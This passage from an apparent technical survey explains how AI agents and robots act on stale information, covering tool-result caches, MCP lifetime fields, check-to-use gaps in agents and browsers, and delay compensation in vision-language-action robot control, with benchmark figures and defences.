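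Training mattered more than how the model received the time. Timestamps didn't help the untrained model, but after training on them, the same model did better than the one with the internal signal. This fits the TicToc results, although a larger model might make more use of timestamps without training.

ChronoState's tasks are also easier than TicToc's in one respect, because the prompt gives the time limit and the model doesn't have to judge how fast the world changes. Even so, accuracy with the internal signal fell to 50.7% on tasks about usage quotas alone, which had appeared in training only in combination with other conditions. A simple program that applied the rules got every task right, so Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks.

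### Caches that keep tool results outside the model

Ordinary code already makes many of the decisions about whether to reuse a tool result. A cache between the model and its tools can return a stored result for a repeated call without running the tool again. The model may then use the old result as if it were new.

#### How ToolCaching decides what to keep

*ToolCaching* (Zhai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cache in which a language model labels each tool call as a lookup or a command and suggests a lifetime for its result. Fixed rules determine whether the result is eligible for storage. The default lifetimes are 60 seconds for real-time data, 300 for the results of calculations and 3,600 for static knowledge. The cache never stores the results of commands, because actions such as sending a message or making a payment have to happen each time. It also doesn't store any result with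 a lifetime of 60 seconds or less.

The cache then estimates the value of keeping each eligible result:

value = λ₁ × delay + λ₂ × (price / size) − λ₃ × e^(−lifetime / τ)

It first rescales delay, price and size to a common range. The λs are adjustable weights, and τ here is the average lifetime of stored results. A slow, expensive call with a short answer scores highly, while the last term penalizes results that will soon expire. The cache groups calls by tool, main parameter and user, and learns which groups to admit. It deletes expired results. When it needs space, it looks only at the least recently used tenth of its entries and removes the one with the lowest combination of value and reuse.

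On a film recommendation task, the cache reduced the average response time by 34%, from 16.2 seconds without it to 10.7 seconds. Zhai and colleagues did not measure how many of the reused results were out of date. On 50 sample calls, the language model got one call type and four lifetimes wrong. If it mistook a command for a lookup, the cache could report success for a repeated command that the tool never carried out.

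A cache that expires results only by age can also return a result that is known to be out of date. If an agent reads a calendar, books a meeting and reads the calendar again ten minutes later, a cache with a one-hour lifetime could return the version without the meeting. To prevent this, the booking would have to delete the stored copy.

#### A cache with a limit on risk

Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, did measure stale results. Their system, FreshCache, stores answers to web questions and reuses them for similar questions. It estimates the probability that a source page has changed:

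P = 1 − 2^(−m × age / half-life)

The half-life is the time in which half of such pages change, and m is 1.5 for complete answers, which depend on more than one page. The researchers sorted questions by how fast their subjects change and estimated half-lives of 22 days for timeless facts, 15 hours for financial facts and news, and 3 hours for live scores and prices. FreshCache reuses an answer only if P is at most 10%, so it can reuse a timeless fact for about 2.2 days, news for 91 minutes and a score for 18 minutes. When an answer is too old, FreshCache may still avoid a search by reusing the list of web addresses, which has a looser limit, and writing a new answer from those pages.

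Mansoor and colleagues collected 8,072 questions, expanded them to 31,201 with paraphrases, and fetched the source pages again at intervals of up to a week. They defined the stale error rate as the share of cache hits for which the content of a source page had changed since storage. These are the results after 24 hours:

| Cache | Stale error rate | Searches saved |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticTTL, with a fixed lifetime for each class of question | 14.9% | 72% |
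| vCache, which learns how similar two questions must be | 7.2% | 47% |
| SCALM, which favours frequently used answers | 5.2% | 96% |
| FreshCache's stores with fixed lifetimes | 23.1% | 99% |
| FreshCache with the formula above | 3.3% | 98% |
| FreshCache with a trained risk model | 0.1% | 97% |

In the fourth row, the fixed lifetimes equal the half-lives, so the cache reuses a page until the chance that it has changed reaches 50%. Estimating the risk removed most of the errors, and the share of searches saved fell by only one or two percentage points.

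The 0.1% is harder to rely on. On two other sets of questions, the trained model classified far fewer answers as reusable, and the researchers recommend the formula for unfamiliar questions. The formula's half-lives are also uncertain. The researchers got 3.3% with half-lives fitted to the first hour of changes, but only 2.2% with their initial guesses. Some fast-changing sites also blocked the software that fetched the pages, so the data probably understate how quickly scores and prices change.

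Many changes to a page, such as a new banner, are harmless. A language model classified only 34.3% of 396 detected changes as ones that would make the stored answer wrong.

### When is a check worth its cost?

FreshCache applies the same 10% limit to every answer, whatever the consequences of a mistake. A better rule compares the expected cost of acting on the old result with the cost of checking. Let p be the probability that the result has changed, L the cost of the wrong action, and c the cost of a check. Acting without a check costs p × L on average, so the agent should check again when

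p × L > c

If there is a 2% chance of change and an error costs $500, the expected loss (p × L) is $10, so any check that costs less than $10 is worth making. A single page with a half-life of 15 hours reaches a 2% chance of change after about 26 minutes.

Most checks cost far less than $10. Zhai and colleagues report that a web search costs about $5 per 1,000 calls, or half a cent each, and takes 0.7 to 2 seconds. If only the price counts and an error would cost $500, a search is worth making once p exceeds 0.001%, which happens in less than a second at the same half-life. If the error would cost only five cents, p has to exceed 10%, which happens after about 2.3 hours. FreshCache's limit therefore suits mistakes that cost little. For a $500 mistake, it allows an expected loss of up to $50 to avoid a search and a new answer that probably cost a few cents.

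The rule depends on several assumptions:

- **Every change makes the action wrong.** If only 34.3% of changes matter, a 2% chance of change gives a 0.7% chance of error, and the most a check is worth falls from $10 to about $3.40.
- **The check returns the current truth.** A check that finds only half of the relevant changes is worth half as much, and one that a cache answers from an old copy is worth nothing. The world can also change again between the check and the action.
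- **Average cost is what matters.** This is reasonable for a shop that issues thousands of small refunds. Someone about to delete the only copy of a file may sensibly pay more for a check than the rule allows.
- **The agent can estimate p.** It needs the data age for this, as well as a rate of change. A constant half-life also fails for something like a price list that changes every Monday morning.

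### What a tool can report about its results

A tool can help the agent estimate p by sending a measurement time, an expiry time or a version with each result. With a measurement time, the agent can calculate the data's age and apply its own validity limit. An expiry time applies the tool's limit, which may not suit the decision. With a version, the agent can check whether anything has changed without fetching the whole result again, but only if the source supports such checks. When Mansoor and colleagues tried this on live websites, only 11.3% of servers reported that a page was unchanged, and the average request took more than half a second.

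The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. In its July 2026 version, *Caching* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires servers to send a lifetime, "ttlMs", with the complete results of six operations. Five of these describe the server or list what it offers, and the sixth reads a resource such as a file. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind the field, explains that the receiving program, the client, previously could not distinguish a list that changes once a day from one that changes every second.

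The client counts the lifetime from the moment it receives the result:

fresh while: current time < time of receipt + ttlMs

If a server sends an hour-old list of hotel rooms with a lifetime of five minutes, the client will treat the list as fresh until it is 65 minutes old. An optional "lastModified" field in the Model Context Protocol could show the list's age, if the server fills it in correctly. Servers may also offer notifications when a resource changes, which end the lifetime early.

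The six operations don't include "tools/call", which an agent uses to run a tool. A flight search or a stock quote obtained this way therefore has no required lifetime, although the tool's developer can still write the measurement time into the result.

Under these rules, an agent that decides to check again can still get an old result. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation, MCP's official Python library has caching on by default. If the agent reads the same file again before the stored copy expires, the library returns that copy without contacting the server. MCP also lets a client return an expired copy when a new request fails, and neither of MCP's two caching fields marks that copy as expired.

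When a cached result expires, the old text stays in the model's prompt. The client fetches a new copy only when something requests the data again, and a model that relies on the text already in its prompt won't make that request. Developers could write the measurement and expiry times beside each result, but judging by the TicToc scores, many models would probably make poor use of them. Code that requires a new reading from the source before any high-stakes action would be more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the model to recognize that time has passed.

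## What goes wrong when the world changes while an AI system is deciding?

Even a new reading can go out of date before an AI system acts on it, because the model takes time to decide. Suppose an agent checks a shared calendar at 10:00:00 and finds the 14:00 slot free. The model spends ten seconds choosing a room and writing an invitation. A colleague books the slot at 10:00:04, and the agent books the same slot at 10:00:10. Many calendars accept overlapping events, so neither the colleague nor the agent's user gets an error message.

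This is a check-to-use gap like the one behind the DynamoDB outage, except that the model's computing time causes the delay. The chance of an accidental clash depends on how often the record changes. If changes come at random, at an average rate of λ per second, the chance that at least one falls within a gap of g seconds is

P = 1 − e^(−λg)

If colleagues change that slot once an hour on average, a ten-second gap gives a 0.3% chance of a clash. For a share price that changes every three seconds on average, the chance is 96%. The formula doesn't cover deliberate interference, because somebody who wants the agent to make a mistake can time the change.

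### Gaps between two tool calls

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a test called TOCTOU-Bench to find out how many ordinary tasks contain such a gap. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office work. They kept 66, removing tasks with fewer than two tool calls, which leave no room for a check and a later use, and tasks designed to test a different kind of attack.

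Lilienthal and Hong then labelled each task by hand, using the reference sequence of tool calls that comes with it. They marked 56 of the 66 tasks as vulnerable, meaning that one call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumed that it hadn't changed. The labels identify opportunities for a mistake, so they don't measure how often agents would make one.

They tested three defences:

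- **Prompt rewriting.** A language model rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, probably because the requests were too specific to leave the agent much choice.
- **State integrity monitoring.** GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions in advance and lists the pairs of calls that could form a check and a use. If the agent is about to complete such a pair, a program halts the call and alerts the user. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of those that the agent planned itself.
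- **Tool fusing.** Software combines a listed pair into a single tool, so the model doesn't have to interpret the first result before making the second call. In the messaging tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences, the share of executed task runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, which on 66 tasks is a drop from about eight runs to five. The average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

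The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83% of the total. The 12% may include only the plans that the monitor flagged. If the monitor caught 14% of about 55 vulnerable plans, it would have flagged eight, which is 12% of 66. In that case, both figures would leave out most of the vulnerable runs. The shorter gap is a more convincing result.

Fusing works best when a simple rule can connect the two calls, such as "book the slot if it is free". It is harder to use when the model has to use judgement between them, for example to decide which of two meetings matters more. Even after fusing, a colleague's booking could still arrive within the remaining 0.08 seconds. Only a version-checked write in the calendar itself would close that gap completely.

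### Browser agents

A browser agent captures a web page as text or a screenshot, sends it to a model, waits for a decision, and then clicks or types. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) define the gap in *Atomicity for Agents* as the time between capturing the page and acting on it. Most of this is the model's planning time, which they estimated at 10 to 15 seconds in their setting.

They tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases. Nine were pages they had built, with a change scheduled during the task, and five were real websites. The agents' success depended on the kind of change and on how they clicked:

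| What changes during the gap | Example | Seven agents that click at screen coordinates | Three agents that select a page element |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layout | An advertisement loads late and covers a link | All failed | None failed |
| The data | A fare rises from $500 to $700, above the user's limit of $600 | All failed | All failed |
| The validity of a step | A one-time login code expires | All failed | All failed |

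An agent that clicks at screen coordinates will hit whatever has moved there. An agent that selects the link itself will still find it after the layout changes, and if the link has disappeared, the click usually fails harmlessly. But neither method helps if the price beside a button changes while the button stays the same.

Because Jiang and colleagues scheduled the changes on their own pages, the failures don't show how often ordinary browsing goes wrong. Some real pages are likely to change while an agent is deciding. The share and Bitcoin prices in two of the real-website cases, for example, update every few seconds, so a ten-second gap will usually contain a change. But the scoring in those two cases is strict, because it counts an agent as wrong if the price it reports has since been updated. Someone who is merely curious about the price of Bitcoin can probably accept one that is ten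 seconds old.

#### Checking again just before the click

Jiang and colleagues' defence adds a check at the last moment:

1. When the agent captures the page, the browser starts recording changes to the page's structure and text, and to the size of its visible parts.
2. The recording continues while the model plans.
3. Immediately before the action, a program reads the record. If the record is empty, the action goes ahead. If it contains a change, the program cancels the action and tells the user.

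This shortens the gap to about 0.13 seconds and adds less than 0.05 seconds to each step. The researchers built the defence into one agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent never made the mistake with the defence, but made it at least once in every case without it.

A warning in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. It couldn't have helped much, because the model receives no information about what happens after the page is captured.

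Jiang and colleagues also tried to defeat their defence by timing changes to fall within the remaining 0.13 seconds. They succeeded in 2 of 1,000 attempts with one timing strategy and 3 of 1,000 with another. A simple timing model in which planning takes 10 to 15 seconds predicts a success rate of up to 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. The defence did better than that, though real planning times are less regular than the model assumes.

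The zero-mistake result doesn't show how many tasks the agent completed, because a cancelled action counts as a mistake avoided. Many pages constantly change in harmless ways, such as showing a new advertisement, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that these changes can cause needless pauses. On a page full of live share prices, the agent might never click. A more selective check would compare only what the action depends on, such as the target button and the price.

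They suggest that browsers could eventually make this check part of the click. An agent would submit the click with a condition, such as the price still being $500, and the browser would perform the click only if the condition held. This would work like a version-checked write, but current browsers have no general way to do it.

Even a browser that recorded changes to the page could check only its own copy. If the last ticket sells and the page doesn't refresh, the browser records no change and the click goes ahead. The shop's server therefore has to check the stock when the order arrives.

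Checking the inputs again doesn't make the model faster, so if a login code expires before the model finishes planning, every attempt will fail. An ordinary script that enters the code without waiting for the model would work better.

### Robots that plan while they move

Many new robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images, the robot's current position and an instruction such as "fold the shirt". The model outputs a block of future movements, often 50, and the robot carries out some or all of them before switching to a new block. The robot can't cancel a block whenever something in view changes, because its own arm is usually moving through the picture.

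Researchers measure the model's computing time in control steps, the regular intervals at which the robot carries out one movement. The inference delay is

d = δ / Δt, rounded down

where δ is the time from the image to the finished block and Δt is the length of a step. At 50 steps a second, each step lasts 20 milliseconds. If computing takes 200 ms, d is 10, so the robot begins the new block with an image that is 10 steps old. A cup on a conveyor belt moving at 0.25 m/s will have travelled 5 cm.

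The image gets older while the robot carries out the block of movements. If the robot makes 25 movements before switching to the next block, the last one starts 34 steps (680 ms) after the image was taken.

The length of the delay depends heavily on hardware and networks. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) calculates delays at 50 steps a second from latency estimates for one widely used model. The delay is one step with a high-end desktop graphics card next to the robot, and 13 steps with a slow cloud server reached over 4G.

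#### Waiting or computing in the background

The simplest robots stop while the model computes. In the example, the robot moves for 500 ms and then waits for 200 ms. Its image is 200 ms old when it starts moving again, but the robot hasn't moved since the image was taken, so the image is still accurate if nothing else in the scene has moved.

Computing the next block of actions in the background removes the pause. But the robot continues with the old block while the model works, so the arm has moved by the time the new block is ready. The image the model planned from is then stale even if nothing else in the room has moved.

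Background computing does let the robot react sooner. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, calculate the worst case, in which something changes just after the camera has captured an image. With computing time L and a block that lasts D, the longest reaction times are

stop and wait: D + 2L

compute continuously in the background: 2L

In the example, these are 900 ms and 400 ms. On the fastest hardware tested, where L was 23.2 ms, the reaction time fell from 546.4 ms to 46.4 ms.

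#### Joining the new block to the old one

Switching abruptly between blocks of movements can make a robot jerk. One block may take the arm over an obstacle and the next may take it underneath, so switching halfway requires a sudden change of direction. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) addresses this with real-time chunking. The algorithm estimates the next delay from the longest recent one and treats the movements the robot will make during that time as fixed. The model then fills in the rest of the new block, with the old plan influencing later movements less.

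Black and colleagues tested this on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including striking a match to light a candle. Adding 100 or 200 ms of delay didn't reduce the rate at which the robot completed its work, whereas with the stop-and-wait method that rate fell steadily as the delay grew. A method that averaged overlapping blocks made the robot shake so badly at these delays that its protective stop triggered.

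The method increases the time needed to compute a block from 76 ms to 97 ms. It also doesn't correct the image, so although the new movements continue smoothly from the old ones, the arm may still go to where the cup used to be.

#### Predicting where the robot will be

VLASH, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, gives the model the robot's expected position at the moment when the new block begins. If each movement is a change of position, the calculation is simple:

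expected position = present position + sum of the movements already planned for the delay

The camera image is not updated. Existing models tend to rely on the image and neglect the position, so they are retrained on examples that pair one image with several later positions, each with its own correct movements.

On Kinetix, a set of simulated tasks such as throwing, catching and balancing, VLASH succeeded 81.7% of the time at a four-step delay, compared with 51.2% for background computing without correction. A real robot returned 11 of 20 table-tennis serves using VLASH and none using any of three other methods, including real-time chunking.

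This is dead reckoning applied to a robot arm, so it can't account for a cup that somebody else has moved.

#### Choosing with a newer image

The camera keeps taking images while the model computes, and *PACT-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one of them to choose the robot's next block. The model first generates several candidate blocks from the old image. One step before the switch, a new image arrives, and the model scores each candidate against it. To score a candidate, the software mixes it with random noise, has the model predict how to remove the noise given the new image, and measures how far the prediction differs from the candidate. The robot uses the candidate with the smallest difference. With a ten-step delay, the image used for this choice would be 20 ms old at the switch, instead of 200 ms.

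These are the success rates on Kinetix:

| Method | One-step delay | Four-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| Background computing without correction | 75.1% | 48.9% |
| Real-time chunking | 89.3% | 62.2% |
| PACT-VLA, choosing among four candidates | 91.1% | 77.2% |

At a one-step delay, the "newer" image is the original one, so the 1.8-point gain must come from having several candidates to choose from. The 15-point gain at four steps is better evidence that the later image helps. On three real-robot tasks, PACT-VLA had a success rate of 82%, compared with 60% for uncorrected background computing. However, it can only choose from candidates the model has already generated, so if the cup has moved further than any of them allows for, the best one will still miss.

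PACT-VLA's 77.2% is lower than VLASH's 81.7%, but the two figures come from differently trained models, and PACT-VLA's main comparison on Kinetix does not include VLASH.

A related method, *DEFLECT* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses later images during training. It generates one block from an earlier image of a recorded task and another from a later image, then trains the model to favour the second block while giving it only its usual, older input. At a four-step delay on Kinetix, this raised VLASH's success rate by 4.2 points. It should help most with motion the model can anticipate, such as that of a steady conveyor belt.

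#### How the methods compare on equal terms

Agouzoul tested four methods with the same software and base models: real-time chunking, a version of it that trains the model to continue from movements already under way, VLASH, and A2C2. A2C2 adds a small second model that runs at every control step and uses the latest image to adjust the next movement.

These are the approximate success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm:

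| Method | No delay | 20-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| Background computing without correction | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Real-time chunking with training for delays up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH with training for delays up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

A 20-step delay is realistic on Agouzoul's own hardware. On an older graphics card, the uncorrected model took 405 ms to produce a block, which is about 20 steps at 50 steps a second.

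VLASH had an unfair advantage in this test. The movement commands in LIBERO can't simply be added to the robot's position to predict its future position, so the software gave VLASH the true future position from recorded data. Its 56% is therefore an upper bound. A2C2's lead of two points at 20 steps is too small to be meaningful with 400 trials per figure, but from 4 to 15 steps it led by about ten points. The test used 50 movements from each block, which probably favoured A2C2, the only method that used a new image partway through a block.

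Real-time chunking did much worse here than on Black and colleagues' robot, where a delay of about 16 steps caused no loss. The two tests used different models and tasks, and most of the real tasks let the robot retry after a mistake. Agouzoul also took each method's settings from the original papers without retuning them. The methods' ranking also changed between benchmarks. The trained version of real-time chunking performed well at long delays on Kinetix, but on LIBERO its success rate fell by more than half. An engineer should therefore test a method on the robot's own task, at the delay its hardware produces. For a simple control loop, an engineer can calculate the limit as the delay margin, but no comparably simple formula exists for a model of this kind.

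#### Which models know how old their image is?

Most of these methods compensate for an old image without telling the model its age:

| Method | What the model learns about the image's age |
|---|---|
| Background computing without correction | Nothing |
| Real-time chunking | Nothing directly, since only the surrounding algorithm uses the delay |
| Real-time chunking with training | The number of movements already under way, which equals the delay in steps |
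| VLASH | The robot's expected position, but no figure for the age |
| PACT-VLA | Nothing, though a newer image decides between the candidates |
| DEFLECT | Nothing new, since the input stays the same |
| A2C2 | How many steps into the block the robot is, for the small second model |

A2C2 has the most explicit signal of staleness. Its second model receives sin(2πk/H) and cos(2πk/H) for movement number k in a block of H movements. The block starts from the old image, so k is also the number of steps since that image. At step 10 of a 50-movement block, the two values are 0.95 and 0.31.

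A2C2's results don't prove that supplying the age helps, because the second model also receives a fresh image at every step. Separating the two effects would require a version with the fresh image but no time signal. The trained version of real-time chunking also learns the delay, but still did poorly on LIBERO at 20 steps.

Agouzoul kept the delay constant within each test, but a real network can stall without warning. A robot that copes well with a 10-step delay may then have to work with an image 60 steps old, or run out of planned movements. It therefore needs a staleness monitor outside the model that brings the arm to a safe stop when the image is older than any delay the engineers have tested.
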